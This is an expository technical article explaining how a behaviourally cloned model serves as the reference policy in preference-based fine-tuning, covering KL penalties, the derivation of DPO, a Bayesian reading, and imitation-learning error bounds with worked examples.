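# Behavioural cloning as the reference policy for preference-based policy improvement

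## What is a cloned reference policy?

Many AI systems learn a task in two stages. First, a system learns to copy examples of people doing the task well, which researchers call behavioural cloning. Then people compare pairs of attempts and pick the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind of attempt more likely. This second stage usually keeps a fixed copy of the system from the first stage and penalises the system being trained for straying from it. Researchers call this fixed copy a reference policy, and it is a cloned reference policy if it came from behavioural cloning. Chat assistants built on large language models are the best-known examples, and versions of this method are also used in robot control.

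Suppose an online shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its staff write a few thousand good answers, and a language model, called the clone, trains on them until it writes much as the staff do. The staff then compare two of the clone's answers to the same question and mark the better one, many thousands of times, and the assistant trains on those marks. Much of the appeal is that marking takes less skill than writing, but the assistant may also become better than the people it copied.

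### Copying demonstrations

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A demonstration is a record of the situations that a skilled person met and the actions that person took. Behavioural cloning searches for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means that it maximises

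Σ log π(a | s),

with the sum running over every step of every demonstration. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this form, and most other work uses it or something close. The logarithm makes neglect expensive. An action to which the policy gives probability 0.5 contributes −0.7 to the sum, and one to which it gives 0.01 contributes −4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to a reward or to how things turned out. The only question is how well the policy predicts what the demonstrator did.

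A language model also fits this scheme. It writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the situation is the customer's question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities. For example, if an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, its probability is about 0.32. The logarithm of this product is a sum of log-probabilities over tokens, which is the cloning objective again. For language models, this training is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the SFT loss as this sum with a minus sign in front, so that training minimises it.

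Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, are slightly more cautious and call SFT "closely related" to behavioural cloning. The training is the same, but the environments differ. A car's next situation depends on the road and the traffic as well as the steering, whereas an assistant's next situation, within one answer, is just the existing text plus one more token.

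Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the cloning objective treats a made-up fact and an unusual synonym alike, since both are tokens the demonstrator did not write. The objective also pushes the policy to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. If a tenth of the shop's staff write vague answers, a faithful clone will be vague about a tenth of the time.

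### Turning comparisons into a reward

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response somebody judged better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found people more consistent at comparing than at scoring.

To learn from such labels, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a judge's choice:

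P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Suppose a customer asks whether worn shoes can be returned, and a direct answer has reward 1 while a vague one has reward 0. The model predicts that judges will pick the direct answer 73% of the time. If the gap were 2, the figure would be 88%, and if the rewards were equal, it would be 50%.

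A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and estimates r. Training adjusts it until the formula predicts the human labels as well as possible. The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its predictions, and developers have to set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero. People misclick and lose concentration however obvious the choice, but the formula implies that mistakes vanish when the difference in scores is large enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random.

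### Measuring distance from the clone

With a reward model in hand, the assistant could simply train for the highest reward. Developers rarely let it do so unchecked, because a reward model makes mistakes and a policy that chases the score can end up exploiting them. They subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy, and the usual measure of movement is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is the average log-ratio of two policies' probabilities, taken over the responses that the first policy produces:

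KL(new || reference) = Σ new(y) × log( new(y) / reference(y) ).

If the earlier question about the shoes had only two possible answers, the clone might give the direct one with probability 0.2 and the vague one with probability 0.8. After some training, the new policy might give them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence would then be 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38 using natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.33, so the order matters. Preference training normally puts the new policy first.

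The quantity that training maximises is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a weight that the developer chooses. With reward 1 for the direct answer and 0 for the vague one, three possible policies come out like this:

| Policy | Chance of direct answer | Expected reward | KL to the clone | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clone itself | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
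| Partly shifted | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Always direct | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

At β = 0.5, a policy that always gives the direct answer scores no higher than the unchanged reference policy, and the policy halfway between them scores highest. At β = 0.1, the penalty for departing from the reference policy is small enough that always giving the direct answer scores highest.

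The penalty also depends heavily on what the clone already does. If the clone gave the direct answer only once in a thousand times, the penalty for raising that answer's probability to 0.6 would be about 3.5 instead of 0.38. If the clone never gave that answer, the penalty would be infinite.

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so there are too many possible answers to list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual workaround. The policy generates an answer, and at each token the software subtracts β times the difference between the policy's log-probability for that token and the reference's. The reward model normally scores the answer once, at the end.

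### The clone's three jobs

In the shop example the clone has three separate uses, which are easy to confuse because one model serves them all. The assistant starts the second stage of training with the clone's weights. The clone also generates the answers that the staff compare. Finally, a frozen copy of it supplies the reference probabilities for the KL divergence in the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, used their supervised model in all three ways, and also sampled from some other sources when they collected comparisons.

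It helps to start from a competent model such as the clone, because a language model with random weights would write gibberish, and a choice between two pieces of gibberish teaches a reward model very little. Comparing the clone's own answers trains the reward model on the sort of answer that the policy will produce, at least early on. Anchoring the policy to the clone then keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues give this reason for their penalty, and add that the penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

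The second and third jobs therefore depend on each other. If the comparisons came from an entirely different source, staying near the clone would no longer mean staying near the data, and this part of the argument for the anchor would be weaker. The mathematics doesn't require one policy to do all the jobs, though, and the field has sometimes used different policies for them.

### From ALVINN to InstructGPT

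Accounts of behavioural cloning usually begin with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained the original version on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with a computed steering direction, and it drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the woods. Pomerleau already planned to train it on a human driver, and did so in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). A person drove for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the steering from the camera image. Its output was a spread of activation over 30 steering directions, which Pomerleau interpreted as a probability distribution, so it was a policy in the sense used here. A driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to get back to it, so Pomerleau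 made 14 sideways-shifted copies of each camera image and corrected the steering to match.

Other groups did the same with logs from skilled operators of complex machinery. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) described feeding such logs to a program that produced a control strategy. They conceded that the early clones were "brittle and difficult to understand".

Learning from comparisons developed separately, and its best-known early form used no clone. Christiano and colleagues started with a randomly initialised policy and showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They trained a reward model on people's choices while training the policy on the reward model. With about 700 human labels, this method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a known reward) on a set of simulated robot tasks. With 900 labels,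 collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips.

Starting from random behaviour works when it occasionally produces something worth preferring, but fails in games that need long chains of correct moves. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that preferences alone made no progress on two such games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They therefore cloned human play first. The clone served as the starting point for training and supplied the first clips for people to compare, which are two of the three jobs of a reference policy. They did not use a KL penalty. Instead, they preserved the demonstrations' influence by adding a term to the training objective that held the value of the expert's actions above the value of the alternatives.

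*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the KL penalty toward a reference policy to preference learning for language models, drawing on earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. The reference was a general language model, GPT-2. For the story-continuation tasks, the researchers first trained it further on novels, but they did not train it on demonstrations of the cheerful or descriptive style they wanted. The human judges looked only at style, and the researchers relied unusually heavily on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. After training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

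A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used a clone instead of GPT-2 as the reference policy. They trained the clone on 123,169 Reddit posts (less a small share held back for checking) and the summaries that the posters had written. They collected 64,832 comparisons for the second stage, which penalised departures from the clone. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times as large. Some of this advantage came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

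Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the recipe to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, and training GPT-3 on these produced the clone. The contractors also ranked responses for another 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Each ranking covered four to nine responses and so yielded 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Most of the responses came from supervised policies, and the KL penalty was measured against the supervised model, so the clone again filled all three roles. Judges preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

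In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO formula still includes the reference policy, and Liu, Fang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that in practice the reference for preference training is the SFT model. DPO made it much easier to train on comparisons generated by other people's models, because it needs only a file of pairs.

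### What the clone still does in a current recipe

Cloning is still commonly followed by training on comparisons. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes SFT on fewer than 100,000 examples and then DPO. But *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a round of SFT after reinforcement learning, meant to close gaps found in testing. For the largest model, that round used 330 billion tokens. The clone it produced cannot have been the starting point for the earlier reinforcement learning.

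The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in late 2025 with its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so its training can be examined more closely. Its post-training has three stages: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a sum is right. *WildTrace* (2026) retraced these stages on the 7-billion-parameter model. DPO started from the SFT checkpoint, the behavioural clone, which by the usual DPO convention was also the reference policy.

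The cloned reference policy no longer generated most of the comparisons. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs set an answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B against one from its much smaller sibling, Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model's answer always counted as the better one. The figures in *GAW-PO* (2026) imply about 260,000 pairs in all, so these pairs made up nearly half of the set. An AI judge labelled another 125,000.

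*Olmo 3* (2025) compares two ways of using pairs of this kind to train the reasoning version of the model. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the score on every test, while DPO on the pairs raised scores, so the useful information lay in the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage, and training on the Qwen pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the AI-judged pairs alone.

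By the last stage, the clone is no longer the starting point either, since reinforcement learning begins from the DPO model. For the previous generation, OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists a KL penalty among the reinforcement learning settings. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran that pipeline with Ai2's scripts and computed the penalty against a frozen copy of the model each run of that stage started from. The reference was therefore a policy that comparisons had already changed, and the original clone constrained reinforcement learning only indirectly, through the earlier DPO stage.

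## What does preference optimisation do to a cloned policy?

In the earlier table for the shoe question, the policy that gave the direct answer 60% of the time scored highest at β = 0.5. A short formula gives the exact best policy for any clone, reward and β. In this case, that policy gives the direct answer 65% of the time. The formula implies much of what preference optimisation can do to a clone, as well as some firm limits on what it can do.

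### Deriving the best policy

Take a single prompt. Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives to response y, π(y) for the probability under the new policy, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the maximum with a few lines of algebra. Taking −β outside both sums turns r into r/β:

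J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms in the bracket merge into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the products in the denominator. The trouble is that those products don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), fixes that and defines a new policy:

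π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting π* into the logarithm leaves a constant over, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π* and its score is β log Z. Any other policy falls short of that score by exactly β times its KL divergence to π* (Zhang, 2026, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*). The same argument applies to each prompt separately.

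The best policy's probability for each response is the clone's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 may keep the policy much closer to the clone in one project than in another.

At the optimum, r(y) − β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) is the same for every response y that the clone can give. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the expected reward minus the penalty. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this condition to test whether training has finished.

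### Four answers to one question

Suppose a different clone is responding to the customer with the worn shoes, and there are four possible answers. A vague answer has reward 0, a direct answer has reward 1, and a direct answer with instructions for returning the shoes has reward 3. The best answer, which mentions that the shoes are still under warranty, has reward 5, but the clone never gives it.

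At β = 1, the factors exp(r) are 1, 2.7, 20 and 148. Multiplying them by the clone's probabilities gives 0.70, 0.79, 0.20 and 0, which add up to Z = 1.69. Dividing each product by Z gives the new policy's probabilities. The table also shows results for β = 0.5 and gives KL in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce.

| Answer | Reward | Clone | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
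|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| With instructions | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Warranty | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Expected reward* | | 0.32 | 0.82 | 2.07 |
| *KL to the clone* | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.2 |

The warranty answer's probability stays at zero because multiplying zero by 148 still gives zero. Changing β or increasing the reward won't change this. If the shop wants this answer, someone must first train the clone to give it, for instance on written demonstrations.

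*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. Suppose the clone gave the warranty answer once in a million times. The best policy would then give it about 0.009% of the time at β = 1, 0.3% at β = 0.5 and 69% at β = 0.2. But a β that low relies heavily on the reward being right, and the formula amplifies errors in the reward as much as real differences in quality.

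To overtake an answer that the clone gives k times as often, a response needs a reward advantage of more than β log k. The clone gives the direct answer 29 times as often as the one with instructions, and log 29 is about 3.4. The answer with instructions has a reward advantage of only 2, so the direct answer stays ahead at β = 1. At β = 0.5 the required advantage falls to 1.7, and the answer with instructions becomes the more likely of the two. The new policy's KL divergence from the clone is then more than seven times what it was at β = 1. Giving the instructions every time would raise the divergence to log 100, or about 4.6 nats. At β = 1 the resulting penalty is larger than the whole reward of 3, so the shop would do better to leave the clone alone.

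### The clone as a prior

Bayes' rule also multiplies starting probabilities by a factor and rescales them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the whole procedure should be understood as Bayesian inference. On their account, the clone is the prior (the state of belief before any evidence), the reward supplies the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

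To make this literal, they first assume that no reward is above zero. This loses no generality, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged. They then define a yes-or-no event, roughly "this response is good", whose probability for response y is exp(r(y)), with β set to 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y given that the response is good is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) divided by Z, the overall probability that a response from the clone is good. This distribution is π*. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, π* is what the clone would write given that the result is inoffensive.

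Filtering has the same result and is easier to picture. Subtracting 3 from the rewards in the example gives the clone's three answers rewards of −3, −2 and 0. If the clone writes 10,000 answers and we keep each with probability exp(r), we keep 5% of the vague ones, 13.5% of the direct ones and all of those with instructions. That leaves about 348 vague answers, 392 direct ones and 100 with instructions, in the proportions 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12 from the table. Filtering for β = 0.5 leaves only about 170 of the 10,000. Filtering can't produce a warranty answer in either case, because the clone never wrote one.

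Preference training is meant to produce a policy that generates the surviving answers directly. One way to do this is to clone again. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on samples from the reference policy, with each sample weighted by exp(r/β), targets the same posterior.

In the Bayesian reading, a smaller β amounts to counting the same evidence more times. For example, updating twice on the same reward at β = 1 gives the policy for β = 0.5. If β goes to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response available. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect search, so the penalty does more than compensate for a bad reward model.

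They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the text, whereas some methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. This is partly a dispute about description, since both framings lead to the same π*. Their distinction between two kinds of failure is more useful. Developers can choose the wrong target, through a bad prior or a bad reward, or choose a good target and fail to reach it.

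The analogy with Bayesian inference is imperfect, though. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the evidence determines how far beliefs should move, whereas here a developer chooses β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such choices. A clone is also an unusual prior because it reflects how often the staff wrote each kind of answer, not how likely each kind is to be good. If they wrote vague answers 70% of the time because they were in a hurry, the prior favours vague answers as strongly as if they had chosen them deliberately.

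When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities is the same under the best policy as under the clone, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. This is because both responses have the same factor exp(r/β). If the clone signs off with "Best wishes" nine times as often as with "Kind regards", and the judges don't care which it uses, the best policy does the same.

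### Reaching the optimum with reinforcement learning

Developers have two main ways of moving a real network towards π*. The older one is reinforcement learning on a reward model, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO makes the tokens in responses that score better than expected more probable, and limits how far one update can move the policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected score. In their survey, Liu and colleagues say the critic adds to the computing and memory burden. Newer algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) avoid using a critic by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

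This route needs the reference to give a sensible log-probability for any action the new policy takes, including actions the clone would seldom take. Cloned robot policies can fail badly at this. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied clones that output a normal distribution over possible movements, with a mean and a standard deviation for each situation. The standard deviation shrank almost to nothing in situations far from any demonstration, where the clone had the least data to support such certainty.

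The KL divergence between two normal distributions includes the squared difference between their means, divided by twice the variance of the reference, which here is the clone. If the means differ by 0.1 and the clone's standard deviation is also 0.1, this term is 0.5. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the term rises to 50. The KL term then heavily penalises the new policy for departing from the clone's mean, even when that mean is a worthless guess, and the training signal becomes unstable.

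Rudner and colleagues considered setting a minimum standard deviation for the clone, but argued that the penalty would still pull the policy towards the clone's bad guess. They instead used a Gaussian process as the clone, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations. Policies trained against it clearly outperformed the leading methods of the time on walking and hand-manipulation tasks. These experiments used a known task reward instead of preference comparisons, but the penalty has the same form in both cases.

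### Deriving DPO

To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking the logarithm of π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

The reward of a response is therefore β times the log of how much likelier the best policy makes it, plus a constant. The constant is the awkward part, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z and it cancels:

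r(A) − r(B) = β log( π*(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β log( π*(B) / π_ref(B) ).

The example confirms this. At β = 1, the best policy makes the answer with instructions 11.9 times as likely as the clone does, a ratio whose log is 2.48. It makes the direct answer 1.61 times as likely, a ratio whose log is 0.48. The logs differ by 2, exactly the gap between the answers' rewards of 3 and 1.

Nobody has π* to hand, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and adjusts π until it predicts the judges' choices. Let w be the response that a judge preferred and l the one that lost, and let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which is the Bradley–Terry curve. The loss for one pair is

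−log σ( β log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − β log( π(l) / π_ref(l) ) ),

and training minimises its average over all pairs. This is the reward model's own loss with β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) in the place of the reward, and for that reason people call this expression the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses nothing. As long as the reference gives every response some probability, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, apart from a constant for each prompt.

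At the start of training, π equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance of every choice is 50%, and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Each update then pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The size of the push is proportional to the probability that π currently gives the wrong choice, so pairs it already predicts well have little influence. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, on some tasks the model degenerated into repeating a word.

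The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference, so a better response can have a higher implicit reward than a worse one and still be less probable, as Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) point out in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. In the example, this happens even at the exact optimum for β = 1, where the answer with instructions has three times the reward of the direct answer but appears a quarter as often.

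DPO needs less from the reference policy than reinforcement learning does. It uses only the reference's probabilities for the responses in the preference dataset, which a developer can compute once before training. However, it assumes that the reference resembles the policy that generated those responses, which is certain only when the cloned policy both generated them and serves as the reference.

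For one set of 170,000 dialogues, Rafailov and colleagues had the comparisons but not the model that generated the responses. They trained a model to clone the preferred responses, then used it as both the starting point and the reference for preference optimisation. They did this to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data. Anyone with a file of comparisons can produce a cloned reference policy in the same way, without separate demonstrations.

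### Why training misses the exact optimum

In theory, PPO and DPO lead to the same π*. Rafailov and colleagues tested both on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward so that they could measure the results. Across 22 training runs with various settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. If both methods had reached the optimum for their settings, they would have traced the same curve of reward against KL, so at least PPO fell well short of it. The test used GPT-2-large and short texts, and it doesn't show that DPO comes closer in general.

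One reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses it samples. By the formula, the reward needed to promote a rare response grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, but the number of samples needed to find it grows in proportion to its rarity. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, drew five responses per question in their main experiments. Five draws from the example clone would miss the answer with instructions 95% of the time. If a run at β = 0.5 never found that answer, its best policy would be a mixture of 75% direct and 25% vague answers, with an objective of 0.52 instead of 0.96.

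Another reason is that the software may optimise a different objective from the one its developers wrote down. Programs have to estimate the KL from samples, and Shah and colleagues show that even an accurate estimate can push the policy in the wrong direction. The plain estimate, the token-by-token log-ratio, gives the correct push on average when programs subtract it from the reward. Some programs instead add it to the loss, which the optimiser minimises directly. There its push averages out to zero, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. The penalty then adds noise without restraining the policy.

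GRPO popularised putting a different estimate in the loss. This estimate varies less from sample to sample, but the gradient it gives there is also biased. Shah and colleagues tested both estimates in both the reward and the loss, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With the plain estimate, training was stable when the estimate was in the reward and often unstable when it was in the loss. With the GRPO-style estimate, training was stable when the estimate was in the loss but collapsed when it was in the reward. Models trained with unbiased gradients scored better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Two teams that report the same β may therefore apply quite different penalties.

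In large training runs, separate machines usually generate the responses, often using a copy of the policy that is several updates old. Zhang describes the usual remedy, which is to weight each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old copy, and to cap extreme weights. The cap keeps training stable but biases the update.

DPO avoids sampling, but with finite data the policy can drift much further from the reference than the chosen β would suggest, unless something else stops it. In the example, judges should prefer the instructions to the direct answer 88% of the time, but a typical dataset contains each pair only once, with one label. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward widens, and doesn't reach zero at any finite gap.

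The network may also be unable to represent π*, as Korbak and colleagues note. In that case the methods approximate π* differently. Maximising the objective finds the policy with the smallest KL(π || π*), which can miss some good responses as long as it avoids bad ones. Fan's weighted cloning instead minimises KL(π* || π), which heavily penalises the network for leaving out any response that π* would produce.

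Finally, developers rarely train until the policy stops changing, and some runs stall earlier. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that this usually keeps policies close to their starting point, even without a KL penalty. The number and size of updates therefore limit how far a policy moves from its clone, much as β does. They also attribute a common loss of variety to the optimisation process. The optimum preserves the ratio between equally good answers, and in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, GRPO kept both rewarded groups of actions at every positive β they tried. But with language models, training on the policy's own samples tends to favour a few of the good answers and neglect the rest.

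## Where does a cloned policy go wrong?

The formula for the best policy takes the clone's probabilities as given, but they are estimates from a limited set of demonstrations. They can be badly wrong in situations the demonstrators seldom met, and even accurate estimates may reproduce something the demonstrators did badly. Preference comparisons can correct some of these faults, but a penalty for deviating from the clone can also preserve them.

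### Too few demonstrations

Suppose a task has S possible situations and lasts H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied a clone that simply keeps a table built from N demonstrations. In a situation that appears in the table, the clone chooses actions in the same proportions as the demonstrator did. Anywhere else it has nothing to go on and chooses arbitrarily. On average, its total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about

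S H² log N / N,

leaving out a constant factor. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the log N disappears.

The S/N part comes from the chance of meeting a situation that no demonstration covered. Common situations are almost sure to be in the table and extremely rare ones hardly matter, so the most troublesome are those that come up about once in N runs. Each has a 37% chance of being absent from the table, so it adds about 0.37/N to the chance of meeting an unknown situation, and S of them add about 0.37 S/N. One factor of H appears because the clone can meet an unknown situation at any step, and the other because it may then earn nothing for the rest of the run.

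With 100 situations, 50 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, S H²/N is 25, or half of the largest possible reward. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves this figure, but doubling the length of the task quadruples it.

No algorithm can do much better than behavioural cloning in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner there is some task on which it loses at least about S H²/N, even if it can act in the environment for N runs and ask the demonstrator what to do at each step. They reduce the loss to about S H^1.5/N when the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to actions and the demonstrator is deterministic.

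For a chat assistant, the transitions are already known, since each token it picks is added to the text. The difficulty is the size of S. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to write the first ten tokens of an answer, too many for any table to cover. A language model therefore has to treat similar situations alike, and a bound based on the number of situations gives little information about how well it will do so.

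### Small mistakes that add up

The factor H² also appears in an older theorem by Ross and Bagnell, which applies to clones of any kind. Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, on average over the situations that the demonstrator visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the clone's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as H²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a mistake may take the clone into situations unlike any in the demonstrations. Its error rate there may be much higher than ε, so one mistake can lead to more.

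In the worst case, the policy fails on every step from its first mistake onward. If ε is 1%, it fails on an average of 0.53 steps in a 10-step task, 1.97 in a 20-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the averages would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

Ross and colleagues saw this happen in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. They trained a simple controller to imitate a human player's steering from the screen image, and it kept falling off the track. More laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were all much alike and included few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., their clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planning program it copied always jumped from further back, so the clone had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted camera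 images were an early attempt to fill a similar gap.

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the clone drive and asks the expert for the right action in each situation the clone gets into. It adds these answers to the demonstrations, trains a new clone on everything, and repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The theoretical guarantee also improves. If the expert could recover from any single wrong action with a total loss of at most u, then a policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself loses at most uHε relative to the expert.

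Like DAgger, reinforcement learning on a reward model has the advantage of training the policy in situations the policy itself reaches. But the KL penalty also compares the policy with the clone in those situations, and the clone may never have been trained on them.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For years, researchers treated the H² as a basic weakness of cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary cloning with the log-probability objective can avoid it altogether. They count the policies that the learner chooses among, instead of the situations. Call this number |Π|, and let R be the largest total reward that a whole run can earn. If the demonstrator never varies and is one of those policies, then with probability 1 − δ the clone's loss is at most

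8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 14% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof compares whole runs. Let ρ be the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree at any point in a run. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same situations, so ρ is the same whether we follow the demonstrator or the clone. The proof therefore doesn't need to account separately for the shift into unfamiliar situations. A run with no disagreement loses nothing and any other run loses at most R, so the average loss is at most Rρ. Because cloning fits the probabilities of whole demonstrations, ρ shrinks in proportion to log |Π| / N.

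This is consistent with the result for tables. Rajaraman and colleagues allowed a separate rule for each step, so log |Π| grows in proportion to H. They also gave a reward at every step, so R grows with H too, and the product again grows as H². A neural network uses the same weights at every step, so log |Π| need not grow with the length of the task. If an assistant gets one score for a finished answer, R doesn't grow with length either.

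Human demonstrators vary, however, so the loss generally shrinks as 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of H.

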